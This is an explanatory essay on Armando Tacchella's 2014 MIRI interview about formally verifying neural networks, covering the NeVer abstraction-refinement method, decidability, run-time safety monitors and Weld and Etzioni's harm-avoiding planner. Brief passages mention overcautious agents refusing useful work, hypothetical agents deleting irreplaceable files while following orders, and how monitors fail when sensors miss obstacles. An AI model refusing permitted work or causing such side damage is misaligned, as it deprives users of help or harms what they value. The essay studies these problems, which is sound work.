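# Armando Tacchella's 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on verifying learning systems

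## Who held the interview and why

On 2 March 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published an interview titled *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, asked six questions of Armando Tacchella, a computer scientist at the University of Genoa. The first two were about a paper by Tacchella and Luca Pulina on proving that a trained neural network's output stays inside fixed limits. (Muehlhauser dated the paper to 2009; it appeared in 2010.) Muehlhauser then asked whether companies and governments would really hold back autonomous robots until someone had shown them to be safe, which methods could give high assurance for such machines, and what Tacchella thought of research that starts from imagined AI systems several decades away. Last, he asked for further reading.

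Tacchella was an associate professor of information systems in the University of Genoa's engineering faculty, and had earned his doctorate at the same university in 2001. He worked on machine learning and on automated reasoning, which is the use of programs to carry out logical deductions. He applied both to designing and monitoring computer-controlled physical machines. In 2007 the Italian Association of Artificial Intelligence gave him its prize for the best young Italian researcher.

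Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, its first aim was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. Yudkowsky soon concluded that getting such machines to share human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute turned to that. By early 2014 it wanted to start a research field on the technical side of this problem, but according to its *2014 review* (2015), it began the year with only one full-time technical researcher. Its papers that year were on subjects far from industrial control, with titles like "Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem".

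### Testing and proof

A neural network is a mathematical function built from simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next units. A training program sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs with the right answers for a set of examples and adjusting the weights repeatedly until the errors are small. In a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the kind of network that Pulina and Tacchella studied, the units are arranged in layers and each layer feeds the next. Training produces a long list of numbers, and an engineer can print them all and still not know why the network gives a particular answer.

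People usually gain confidence in a learning system by testing it on sample inputs. Suppose a network reads the temperature and pressure of a boiler and sets a valve somewhere between 0 and 100 percent open. If each sensor can report a thousand different values, there are a million possible pairs of readings, and a thousand passed tests cover only one pair in a thousand. The other 999,000 may well be fine too, but the tests do not rule out a pair that makes the network open the valve fully when it should not.

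Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, meets a specification for every allowed input. The specification states precisely what the system must or must not do, for example that the valve must never open beyond 80 percent. A successful proof covers all million pairs at once, but only for the specified property. A network that kept the valve at 10 percent while the boiler overheated would still meet this specification.

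André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University, who builds verification tools for trains, aircraft and robots, described this gap in Muehlhauser's *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014). He explained that verification addresses the question "did I build the system right?" and validation addresses "did I build the right system?" A mistake about the world can leave an engineer with a true proof that "just does not apply to reality, because its assumptions aren't met". Platzer also described someone else's robot controller, built without verification, that kept colliding with things, partly because its programmers had assumed walls stay still. Walls do stay still, but an obstacle can come around a corner at speed. Platzer's group had proved its own controller safe against obstacles that move freely up to some maximum speed, and that controller slowed down at corners and tended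 to avoid narrow doorways. His postdocs thought it overcautious until Platzer worked out why it had to behave that way.

### The 2013 post on transparency

Muehlhauser opened the interview by quoting his summary of *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a MIRI blog post he had written in August 2013. He found it hard to say what the field's consensus was, so he presented the post as an account of one common view. On this view, testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it, and seeing how it works gives people further ways to check it. However, many of AI's most useful methods are among the hardest to inspect. Logic-based systems are easier to inspect than statistical ones, but fewer people use them. Muehlhauser allowed for exceptions and noted that some researchers were trying to make statistical methods more transparent.

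Neural networks were a leading example of the opaque kind. Muehlhauser quoted Nusser (2009), who had written that people in safety-related fields distrust such networks even when they score very well on the available data, because nobody can feasibly prove that they will perform well on every possible input. Pulina and Tacchella had worked on a very close problem, but the post mentions them only in a footnote, where Muehlhauser discussed ways to extract human-readable rules from networks and cited Pulina and Tacchella (2011) without comment. The placement was slightly odd, because their method extracts no rules, as Tacchella made clear in the interview. Muehlhauser asked about their work in his first interview question, half a year after the post.

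Muehlhauser also wrote at length in the post about formal verification, which he treated mainly as an advantage of logic-based systems. Chip designers were its best-known users, especially after a division bug cost Intel $500 million, and researchers had applied it to flight control, railway control, pacemakers and compilers. On its limits, he mostly quoted Fox (1993), an earlier writer on safety engineering for AI. Fox thought the methods slow, hard to use and perhaps practical only for fairly modest applications. He also pointed out that a proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee the conditions and hazards the system will meet in use. That is difficult even when the designer knows, in principle, every parameter that matters, and real systems are to some degree open to unpredictable events. A proof about software also holds only if the software runs as written, but in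 practice data gets corrupted, users make errors and versions clash.

Of these objections, the one about foresight seems to me the most damaging for robots.

Engineers can easily state that a number must stay between two others, but Muehlhauser supposed in a later interview that they were very far from having a formal requirement that captures the plain meaning of "never injure a pedestrian."

Muehlhauser also had doubts about the common view, and wondered whether it holds at larger scales. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to follow than a Bayesian network (a web of variables linked by probabilities) with 200 nodes, but with 100,000 of each the advantage could disappear, since one can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of a given statement. He was unsure that logic versus statistics is the right distinction, because an engineer can express a probabilistic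 model of the world in either. He also asked how much transparency depends on the system itself and how much on the tools for inspecting it. The Genoa work improves the tools. Verification leaves the network's weights as unreadable as before but gives the engineer a better way to find out what the network can do.

Muehlhauser stated his caution about proofs in the title of MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (October 2013). MIRI used "Friendliness" to mean that an advanced AI has a good effect on the world.

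### What the interviews were for

In MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014), Muehlhauser gave five reasons for this branch of MIRI's work, which included the interviews. He wanted to test MIRI's assumptions on people who might disagree, learn things that bear on strategy, make it easier for other researchers to contribute, get to know researchers who might one day help, and explain parts of MIRI's outlook. Each interview took a few hours of staff time, compared with 10 to 60 hours for an in-depth analysis. MIRI had published 16 interviews in the second half of 2013, and Muehlhauser planned at least four a month for 2014.

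He thought the interviews had built relationships, but that they and the other work had given weak confirmation of MIRI's assumptions at best and had changed its views only a little. He did not say which purpose he had in mind for Tacchella's interview. The question about economic and military pressure to release robots early looks like an attempt to test an assumption on someone who might disagree.

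Muehlhauser (2014) announced the interview with Tacchella in *Research Updates* in March 2014, along with eight others on subjects ranging from space colonization to biological attacks. MIRI published 54 interviews that year. Nearly all began in 2013 or early 2014, because MIRI gave the interviews a lower priority halfway through 2014, citing "apparent diminishing returns". This fitted *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), in which MIRI chose to focus on mathematics and leave most strategic research to groups such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

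### The other verification researchers

Several of the 2014 interviews were with researchers who prove things about software, and Muehlhauser asked each of them some of the same questions. He read Platzer, Tacchella and Gerwin Klein, an Australian verification researcher, the same passage from Levitt (1999). Levitt had argued that robots in open surroundings cannot rely on control theory, the mathematics of feedback, because nobody can model in advance everything the robots will meet, and that they would have to weigh decisions as they went. Platzer was unconvinced, arguing that decision theory needs even more models than control theory. Klein suggested pairing a complex controller with a simple, well-verified one that takes over when the vehicle leaves safe limits.

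Muehlhauser had also noticed "two cultures" among AI scientists, which he described to Emil Vassev of Lero, the Irish software engineering center, in *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*. Members of the first stress that formal methods can handle only limited systems, so they build something that works and try to make it safe near the end. Members of the second think that strong guarantees generally require designing for safety from the ground up. Muehlhauser placed most machine learning researchers in the first group and Kathleen Fisher, a program manager at the US military research agency DARPA, in the second.

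Vassev saw a place for both approaches but leaned toward Fisher's. He said formal methods complement testing rather than replace it, because people make mistakes when they turn requirements into formal statements. His intuition was that combining the two might give "up to 99% safety guarantee", though it is unclear what the percentage would measure.

Klein had the better evidence for designing software with proof in mind. He had led the project that in 2009 produced the first machine-checked proof that a general-purpose microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, meets its specification. The kernel, seL4, has about 10,000 lines of code, compared with a few million in Linux. Klein told Muehlhauser that verifying software not designed for verification would cost far more, and that serious faults would be found too late to do much about them. He had heard someone call this approach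 "post-mortem verification".

Tacchella does not belong fully to either group. He and Pulina tried to verify a network only after it had been trained in the ordinary way, which is post-mortem verification by Klein's standard. But Klein's objection is weaker here than for a kernel, because an engineer who finds a fault in a network can retrain it, and the Genoa method included a procedure for doing so.

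Muehlhauser expressed his hopes for verification most clearly in a conversation on 21 January 2014 with Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, which MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase. He imagined an AI system that uses whatever works for vision and movement, around a fairly small, formally verified core that makes the decisions. His model was seL4, which runs underneath ordinary, unverified drivers. He thought that in a couple of decades such a core might be a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4, or millions of lines of code. Michael Fisher of the University of Liverpool had a similar design in mind when he told Muehlhauser, in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, that he wanted to keep the decision-making part as small as possible because verification is costly and scales badly.

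Steinhardt was less sure that anyone needs to prove AI systems safe. He thought researchers were already fairly good at finding proofs, and that writing formal requirements that match what people want was much harder. Another difficulty is that the verified core has to act on what the unverified parts supply. If a neural network handles the vision and wrongly reports an empty road, even a flawless decision procedure will drive on. Pulina and Tacchella had set out to prove something about the learned parts themselves, beginning with networks with a single hidden layer.

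## Proving limits on a neural network's output, 2010 to 2012

The paper that Muehlhauser dated to 2009 is Pulina and Tacchella's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, from the 2010 conference on Computer Aided Verification. There seems to be no earlier version, since the reference list contains none and both men later dated the work to 2010. A few people had already tried to formally verify a learned function of this kind, though Pulina and Tacchella believed that nobody had done it before. In *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, a survey that Pulina and Tacchella helped to write, Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018) trace the first attempts to Zakrzewski (2001) and Pullum and colleagues (2007), and say that the motive was mostly avionics.

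### The network and the output bound

The networks in the 2010 paper have n inputs, one hidden layer of m units and a single output. Hidden unit number j first forms a weighted sum of the inputs:

y_j = a_j1·x_1 + … + a_jn·x_n + b_j

The a's are weights and b_j is a constant, the unit's bias. The unit then applies the logistic function, σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)), an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The output of the whole network, ν(x), is a weighted sum of the results plus one more constant:

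ν(x) = c_1·σ(y_1) + … + c_m·σ(y_m) + d

Even with a single hidden layer, a neural network with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes.

Each input has an allowed interval. The output bound requires ν(x) to lie between two fixed numbers, l and h, for every allowed x. Pulina and Tacchella had in mind cases where an out-of-range answer is unacceptable, such as the reach of an industrial arm or the dose of a drug. The exponential in σ makes the formula awkward for a program that reasons about arithmetic, so they proved the property for an abstraction, a simpler model whose possible outputs include all those of the real network.

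### Replacing the curve with boxes

The abstraction replaces numbers with intervals, an approach that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analyzing programs. If one input lies in [1, 2] and another in [3, 5], their sum lies in [4, 7], and weighted sums work the same way.

The curve σ needs more care. It is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so over any distance p it rises by at most p/4. Cut the horizontal axis into pieces of width p. Over each piece, draw a box whose bottom is the value of σ at the piece's left end and whose top is p/4 higher. The curve cannot get out of these boxes. At the far left, where σ is below p/4, the box simply runs from 0 to p/4, and at the far right it runs from 1 − p/4 to 1. Given an interval of inputs, the abstract version of σ returns everything from the bottom of the leftmost box to the top of the rightmost. (The printed formula has σ(⌊x/p⌋),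 which works only if one reads it as σ(p⌊x/p⌋), the value of σ at the left end of the piece containing x.)

The remaining problem is linear arithmetic plus a list of cases, which an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can handle. Such a solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. Pulina and Tacchella wrote a tool, NeVer (for "Neural networks Verifier"), which gives a solver named HySAT the allowed inputs, the abstract network, and the condition that the output falls outside [l, h]. If HySAT finds that these cannot all hold, the abstract network's output always stays within [l, h] for the allowed inputs. The real network's output does too, because the abstract network's outputs include all of the real network's outputs.

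If HySAT finds a solution, it returns an interval for each input. NeVer takes the midpoint of each interval and runs the real network on these midpoints. If the output is outside the bound, the fault is real, and NeVer stops and reports the network as unsafe. Otherwise, NeVer treats the counterexample as spurious and moves to refinement, dividing p by a fixed number and starting again with narrower boxes.

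Suppose the smallest possible network, ν(x) = σ(x), takes inputs between 0.3 and 0.9 and must never output more than 0.73. With p = 0.5, the largest input falls in the box that starts at 0.5, and the top of that box is σ(0.5) + 0.125 = 0.747, so the check fails. If HySAT returns the whole interval as its counterexample, the midpoint is 0.6. The real network gives σ(0.6) = 0.646 there, which is within the limit, so the counterexample is spurious. With p = 0.05, the last box starts at 0.9 and its top is σ(0.9) + 0.0125 = 0.723, so NeVer has proved the property.

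A smaller p does not always give a tighter enclosure, although Pulina and Tacchella write that it does. The boxes move as they shrink, and in this example the upper bound at p = 0.413 is 0.799, which is worse than at p = 0.5. But the top of a box is never more than p/4 above the curve. The true maximum here is 0.711, so any p below about 0.076 is small enough.

The midpoint test can also miss a real fault. If the limit in the example were 0.70, the network would break it, since σ(0.9) is 0.711, but the midpoint would still give 0.646 and NeVer would classify the counterexample as spurious. This mistake wastes time but can't make a "safe" verdict wrong, because that verdict comes only from the solver, and no choice of p can bring the upper bound below 0.711. NeVer repeats the loop until HySAT happens to return a narrower interval, such as [0.88, 0.90], whose midpoint exposes the fault.

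### The robot-arm experiment

Pulina and Tacchella tried NeVer on a simulated PUMA 500, an industrial arm with six joints. Their network took the six joint angles and predicted where the end of the arm would be along one axis. They trained it on 141 simulated examples, all with the end of the arm within 0.35 m of the center, the range they considered safe. The network had three hidden units and a total of 25 adjustable numbers, and training took 0.64 seconds.

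The network was good by ordinary standards. They retrained it repeatedly with one example left out and tested it on that example. The typical error was 0.024 m and the worst was 0.123 m.

NeVer could prove only that the output stays within ±0.575 m, a range 64% wider than the desired one. Little of the excess came from the coarseness of the method, because NeVer found joint angles that actually pushed the network's output beyond ±0.55 m. For one input, the network predicted 0.484 m when the end of the arm was at 0.17 m, an error more than twice as large as the worst one in ordinary testing.

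The proofs at these limits took a few seconds each, but only because NeVer started with wide boxes. For the easy limit of ±0.65 m, HySAT needed 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05, and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. With three hidden units, using ten times as many boxes per unit gives the solver up to a thousand times as many combinations to consider, so this method could not handle a network with three hundred units.

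### Repair

Pulina and Tacchella considered redesigning an unsafe network more of an art than a science, and they wanted to automate some of it. A spurious counterexample is an input at which the network would break the bound if it were somewhat less precise. They suspected that such inputs also reveal weak spots in the real network. Their repair method retrains the network with these inputs added to its training examples.

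They first did this by hand. They took an input that NeVer had flagged while checking ±0.575 m, got the true position from the simulator, added the pair to the training set and trained a new network. For comparison, they trained ten control networks, each with one randomly chosen input and its true position added instead. Then they did a second round, starting from the enlarged training set.

| Training data | Proved range | Range for the ten controls |
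|---|---|---|
| Original 141 examples | ±0.575 m | – |
| Plus one flagged input, simulator's answer | ±0.40 m | ±0.47 to ±0.60 m |
| Plus a second flagged input, simulator's answer | ±0.355 m | ±0.40 to ±0.56 m |
| Automated repair, network's own answers | ±0.45 m | no controls |

The flagged input did better than all ten random ones in both rounds. This is decent evidence that flagged inputs are useful, but it comes from one arm and one repaired network per round, and Pulina and Tacchella said they had no theoretical explanation for the result.

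The automated version is harder to judge. People mostly use neural networks when they do not know the true function, so there may be no simulator to provide the correct output. In that case NeVer adds the flagged input to the training set with the network's own output, which can reinforce the network's mistakes. NeVer had flagged as spurious the input for which the network predicted 0.484 m instead of 0.17 m, and automated repair would have added the wrong figure to the training set. The proved range did shrink to ±0.45 m, but without control networks it is unclear how much of this was due to chance variation in retraining. The paper also gives no prediction errors for the repaired networks, which might have become less accurate.

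Tacchella was more confident in the interview. He told Muehlhauser that repair exposes a network to overfitting, where it matches its training examples closely but does badly on new inputs, but that he and Pulina had controlled for this and it "never occurred in our experiments". The paper has no measurement of overfitting after repair, so he may have been thinking of later work. When Pulina and Tacchella kept p fixed at 0.5 in the paper, repair took 36 rounds and enlarged the training set by about a quarter, which they thought carried a high risk of overfitting. They also found that retraining with a single extra example sometimes lost a bound that NeVer had previously been able to prove, so an engineer has to verify a repaired network from scratch.

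Muehlhauser also asked whether any of this helps explain a network. Tacchella replied that it depends on what "explain" means. The method shows whether the network's behavior fits the specification and, if not, which inputs it fails on, so the user can collect more data for those inputs. For the arm, the engineer gets a list of joint angles at which not to trust the network. The method does not show which rule a given neuron carries out.

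### Is the problem undecidable?

Tacchella gave a theoretical reason for using an abstraction. Useful networks contain functions like the logistic function or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), both S-shaped curves, and he told Muehlhauser that any logic dealing with these directly "is bound to have a non-decidable decision problem". A problem is decidable if some program can answer every instance of it correctly in finite time. Nobody has proved that the problem is undecidable for these functions.

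The question goes back to Alfred Tarski, who showed in 1951 that statements about real numbers are decidable if they use only addition, multiplication and order, and asked whether they remain decidable if they also use the exponential function. According to *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026), Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that they do if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This conjecture limits how many algebraic relations can hold among a set of numbers and their exponentials. Macintyre and Wilkie also showed that decidability is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture. Berarducci and Gallinaro give a new proof of the 1996 result but still have to assume the conjecture, as does *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (D'Aquino and Eterović, November 2026), which is on a related problem. Tarski's question is therefore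 open, and if Schanuel's conjecture is true, Tacchella was wrong.

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, connected Tarski's question to neural networks. They considered networks built from the logistic function, tanh, ReLU (which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero) and NLReLU, which is the logarithm of one plus the ReLU. They proved that verification of such networks is decidable exactly if Tarski's problem has a positive answer. One direction is easy, since one can rewrite y = σ(x) as (e^x + 1)·y = e^x. For the other, they had to build multiplication and a version of the exponential out of the network's own parts. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and for x between 0 and 1 they obtained the logarithm from the identity

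ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x)

This step needs NLReLU, which is uncommon in practice, so questions about networks without it may be easier to decide. The proven undecidability result is for a richer logic that includes sine as well as the exponential. Sine returns to zero at regular intervals forever, so formulas can use it to pick out the whole numbers, and arithmetic on whole numbers is undecidable.

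In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) proved that verification is decidable for networks like those in the 2010 paper, with logistic units, one hidden layer and interval inputs, whether or not Schanuel's conjecture holds. Their theorem requires the exponentials of the biases, and of suitably scaled interval endpoints, to be rational numbers. Taken literally, this rules out nearly every network stored on a computer, because computers store these values as rational numbers, and e raised to a nonzero rational power is never rational. But an engineer could meet the condition by shifting the biases and endpoints by arbitrarily small amounts.

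The abstraction can still be justified, because a decidable problem can take far too long to solve. Pulina and Tacchella had given the amount of computation required as a second reason for simplifying the network. Tacchella was also right that their own loop might never finish, because each refinement can produce another spurious counterexample.

### Kuper's objections and the 2012 paper

In *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), the computer scientist Lindsey Kuper was friendly but skeptical about the method. She found the method's network tiny. A beginner's tutorial of the time trained a much larger one on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and the networks that won image-recognition contests had tens of millions of weights. Repair seemed especially impractical to her because it retrains the network repeatedly, and large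 networks could take days or weeks to train. She thought verification alone might still be useful.

She also found the output bound "kind of boring". Anyone who needs a number to stay within a range can clamp it with a line of code that replaces any value above the maximum with the maximum. This objection to the proof seems right to me, but it works less well against the counterexamples. For the input where the network predicted 0.484 m, a clamp would return 0.35 m, which is in range but still 0.18 m from the truth, and nobody would learn that the network was wrong.

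The choice of task puzzled her too, since anyone who knows the joint angles can calculate the position of the arm's end by adding vectors, without any learning. She also could not see how the method would apply to classification. An output range makes sense for a position or a steering angle, but it is not obvious what a "safe" range would be for a network that detects whether a pedestrian is in the crosswalk.

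By then, *Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2012) had dealt with some of this. It extensively compared the solvers then available, and followed *NeVer* (Tacchella, 2011), which presented the tool itself. Kuper had only skimmed the 2012 paper, but she described two changes in it. It added a property called "local safety", which as she understood it requires that an input close to a training example give an output close to that example's output. Clamping cannot guarantee this. It also used a harder arm task, in which the network predicts internal forces and torques from the joints' positions and velocities. This function is much harder to work out by hand because it involves gravity, inertia and Coriolis forces.

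The comparison did not solve the problem of size. Pulina and Tacchella presented network verification as an outstanding challenge for SMT solvers, and later researchers cited their results as evidence that general-purpose solvers, given a whole network at once, could not handle more than about 20 hidden units. Classification also remained open, though Kuper thought local safety might be a good place to start. In a second post, *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* (2016), she wrote that the follow-up had addressed some but not all of her concerns. She was more excited about a new method that went through a network one layer at a time and could handle much larger networks, including image classifiers.

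## Tacchella's views on autonomous robots and future AI, 2014

Before the interview, Tacchella wrote to Muehlhauser that he was "quite skeptical that we will see any strongly autonomous robot around" unless people could show convincingly that it was harmless to its environment. By strong autonomy he meant, roughly, that a robot acts in open surroundings without an operator ready to take over. Aircraft makers rely on design methods meant to rule out errors from the start ("correct by construction") and on long records of use without failure ("proven in use"), but he doubted that these alone could make such robots safe. He also expected formal analysis to matter more for robots than for any other product.

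Muehlhauser questioned the forecast about release, asking whether companies and armies would really hold back strongly autonomous robots until they had as much confidence in them as people now demand of autopilot software. He argued that they have tremendous incentives to build ever more capable machines without waiting for safety work to catch up.

Tacchella partly agreed, saying that engineers know this pressure very well. He cited a catalog of more than 100 software "horror stories" as a reason not to rule out something bad happening when autonomous robots reach the market. If a robot has weak autonomy, or is unlikely to do serious harm, its maker may accept some accidents because eliminating them would cost too much. He expected ordinary risk analysis and good engineering practice to prevail for this group, which would presumably include even an unsupervised robot vacuum cleaner. But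 for robots with both strong autonomy and a real potential for serious harm, he expected "a strong deterrent" against stretching traditional methods to situations they cannot handle.

Tacchella did not say who would provide the deterrent, or why it would outweigh the fear of losing a market to a rival. He also did not discuss military robots, which are the hardest case for his forecast because an army that wants a weapon would not delay using it until it was proven harmless.

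### Parcels without a driver

As an example, Tacchella imagined Google selling its autonomous car as an ordinary product, like a mobile phone. A shipping company could then buy a fleet and send the cars out with nobody inside to deliver parcels to customers' doors. Tacchella thought this was technologically feasible in 2014 but did not expect to see it "any time soon", and he gave an ethical, a technical, an economic and a legal reason.

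The technical obstacle is ensuring that a self-driving car will never behave hazardously when there is no operator to press an emergency stop. Airliners, by contrast, have highly trained pilots who can switch to manual control if the autopilot fails.

Even if engineers knew how to ensure safety, doing so might cost more than the deliveries are worth. Aircraft makers can afford redundant parts, stress tests and preventive maintenance because an airliner earns far more than a parcel van.

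The legal question is who pays after an accident: the carmaker, the firm that put the system together, the supplier of the AI, or the operator who configured the car. A proof of safety might help answer this, but it would not settle it. Every proof rests on assumptions, and after a crash investigators could look for the one that failed and ask who was responsible for ensuring it held.

Tacchella raised an ethical obstacle, asking whether people really want to let a machine decide to run down a pedestrian. An autopilot can kill people too, he said, but not by its own "will". However, a car that hits a pedestrian because its camera missed her has failed in the same way as a faulty autopilot. The ethical objection applies to the rarer case in which the car detects the people around it and has to choose. A proof would help least with this obstacle, because it could show that the car follows its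 rule for such cases but not that the rule is acceptable.

Three of the four obstacles could therefore keep delivery cars off the road even after a perfect proof. This makes the forecast hard to test, because the cars may fail to appear for reasons such as insurance or cost. They may also appear because their makers convinced regulators with something much weaker than a proof, and Tacchella never said what would count as "convincing".

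### Deciding on the move

Muehlhauser then read Tacchella a passage in which Levitt (1999) argued that control theory cannot cover everything a robot will meet in open surroundings. Levitt added that stopping the robot at every surprise would be impractical and sometimes unsafe, so robots would have to "engage in decision processes". Muehlhauser took this to mean decision theory, in which a program estimates how likely and how good or bad each outcome of each action is, then picks the action with the best expected result. For example, a car that detects a shape in the road, probably a plastic bag but possibly a child, would brake if the small chance of hitting a child outweighed the nuisance of stopping.

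Tacchella agreed about control theory but doubted that a robot could do this kind of reasoning fast enough. Even for true-or-false facts, the methods known in 2014 could take exponential time. Thirty such facts have about a billion combinations, and each further fact doubles the number. Good shortcuts might exist, but a robot also has deadlines. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 meters every second, so a program that usually answers in a hundredth of a second but occasionally takes ten seconds is dangerous even if its answers are always right. Tacchella accepted that future advances might overcome this objection about computing power.

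He also thought that verification before release would probably not be enough to keep a strongly autonomous robot safe. One reason was the number of states to check, since ten components with ten states each have ten billion joint states. Another was that logics rich enough to describe time, space and probability can be undecidable.

Michael Fisher told Muehlhauser that such a logic has to express, for example, that when someone asks the robot for something, the probability that it replies within 30 seconds is at least 80%. Fisher also wanted to verify what the robot believes and intends when it replies. At the time, his group could verify an agent's reasoning or its probabilities, but not both together.

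Tacchella's remaining reason was that designers can hardly describe in advance most of the situations a robot will meet. More computing power would not help with that. Levitt had raised the same problem against control theory.

Tacchella therefore expected engineers to design the robot to be correct by construction, and to formally verify and test it during design and implementation. The robot would also do some light reasoning while running, probably with run-time monitors, which are small programs that check safety conditions. He thought design tools could generate these monitors automatically.

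A simple monitor might compare speed with distance. A robot that moves at speed v, takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate a comes to a stop after traveling

v·t + v²/(2a)

At 10 meters per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 meters per second squared, the stopping distance is 2 + 10 = 12 meters. The monitor brakes as soon as the nearest obstacle is 12 meters away. If obstacles can approach at up to 1.5 meters per second, the monitor has to add 3.3 meters, because stopping takes 2.2 seconds. The calculation takes almost no time, and an engineer can prove that the monitor applies the rule correctly without understanding the neural network that chose the speed.

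Klein's simple backup controller was a similar idea, and Fisher had noticed other roboticists adding a "monitor" or "governor" that assesses an action before the robot takes it. But a monitor relies on its inputs, so one designed to brake for obstacles will not brake if the sensors miss them. It also needs a safe action to fall back on. Stopping is usually safe in a warehouse but may cause an accident on a highway.

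Tacchella's last ingredient was a robot body made of soft materials. These limit the harm if everything else fails. They also make safety easier to prove, because if an arm's touch can't injure people, there is no need to prove that it never touches anyone. This approach suits a robot that hands people things better than it suits a car.

### Bottom-up and top-down research

Muehlhauser called this a "bottom up" view of long-term AI safety, meaning that it builds step by step on the methods that already give assurance for today's limited systems. He thought most people working on AI safety would say something similar. "Top down" research starts by imagining the AI systems of several decades from now and lets those speculations guide present work. He gave three examples:

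- Lampson's description of the "confinement problem", which is how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on. It led to a field of research on covert channels, the hidden routes by which programs can pass information.
- Orseau and Ring (2012) on the boundary between an agent and its environment. Most AI models assume a clean boundary, but a real program runs on hardware that is part of the world.
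- Weaver (2013) on paradoxes in rational agency. Muehlhauser hoped this would lead to research on how an AI can reason coherently about changing its own decision-making code.

Only Lampson's work had already produced a field, and it is not a very pure example, because multi-user computers already existed when he wrote. Muehlhauser could only say what he hoped the other two would inspire.

Tacchella did not know any of the three. He admitted an engineer's bias toward bottom-up work, which he preferred to call "reductionist" and "pragmatic", but he thought speculation useful "to prepare the ground for more tangible achievements". He argued that existing technology was already driving cars, and that if people wanted such robots as products within a few years, researchers should use existing science to make them trustworthy.

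Bottom-up research studies machines that already exist, so researchers find out when they are wrong. Pulina and Tacchella could run their network on a suspect input and check its output. The argument for top-down research is that some problems may take decades to solve and may not show up in today's systems. For example, an output bound on a fixed network doesn't apply to a machine that rewrites itself. But top-down researchers may be speculating about machines that nobody ever builds, and it can take a long time to discover this.

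### A planner that avoids harm

Muehlhauser's examples reminded Tacchella of a paper he often cited, Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994). He said it had raised the AI community's concern about "unleashing" strongly autonomous agents and had given him useful guidelines and vocabulary, though he found it slightly outdated. His own forecast closely resembles Weld and Etzioni's warning that society would reject such agents without "some credible means of making them safe". In that warning, the public is the deterrent, which would fill the gap in his answer about incentives.

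The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Weld and Etzioni, at the University of Washington, were interested in agents that cause damage while following instructions. In their hypothetical examples, a robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable documents.

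Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of constraint. If a user declares dont-disturb(C), no action in the agent's plan may make condition C false if it was true at the start. Under restore(C), the agent may make C false temporarily but must make it true again by the end. A dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's orders, which in turn override a restore constraint. Dont-disturb constraints can never contradict one another, because the agent does not have to fix existing violations and can therefore satisfy them all by doing nothing.

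The planner builds a plan by adding actions that achieve its goals. Before adding one, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint and works out when the effect would break the constraint. If there is a threat, it has four options:

- Disavow: the effect was already true at the start, so the action changes nothing.
- Confront: the harm happens only under some condition, and the planner makes sure that the condition is false.
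- Evade: the planner adds a step that makes the effect harmless.
- Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

Suppose the user forbids deleting any file that is not backed up on tape, and the planner evaluates deleting paper.tex to free space. It cannot disavow the effect, because the file exists, and it cannot confront it, because the deletion is unconditional. It can either copy the file to tape first, which is evasion, or leave the file alone.

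Each check takes little computation, since the amount grows only with the number of effects times the length of the constraint. The planner may still have to search much longer for an acceptable plan, or may never stop searching. A bigger weakness for robots is that Weld and Etzioni assumed an agent that knows everything relevant about the initial state, is the only cause of change, and can predict exactly what its actions will do. A delivery car in traffic meets none of these assumptions. Weld and Etzioni named the assumptions of a static world and complete information as the most important to weaken.

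They made little progress on the part of Asimov's law that forbids allowing harm through inaction. An agent that tried to prevent all harm might refuse useful work and spend its time looking for dangers, and they guessed users would find it "extremely annoying".

### Checking again after learning

Tacchella discovered Weld and Etzioni through the work of Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory, and he recommended *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) as her most relevant paper. Gordon applied their call to arms to agents that keep learning after release. Such an agent may learn something that makes its verified plan unsafe, so it has to verify the plan again after every change, and quickly enough to remain useful.

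Gordon's plans are finite-state automata, which are diagrams of states joined by arrows labeled with the conditions for moving along them. In the running example, a far rover on Mars collects samples and hands them to a second rover, which takes them to a lander that transmits data to Earth. Two properties the plan must satisfy are that the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting, and that whenever the far rover delivers something, the lander eventually receives. A model checker, a program that searches every state the combined plan can reach, confirmed both.

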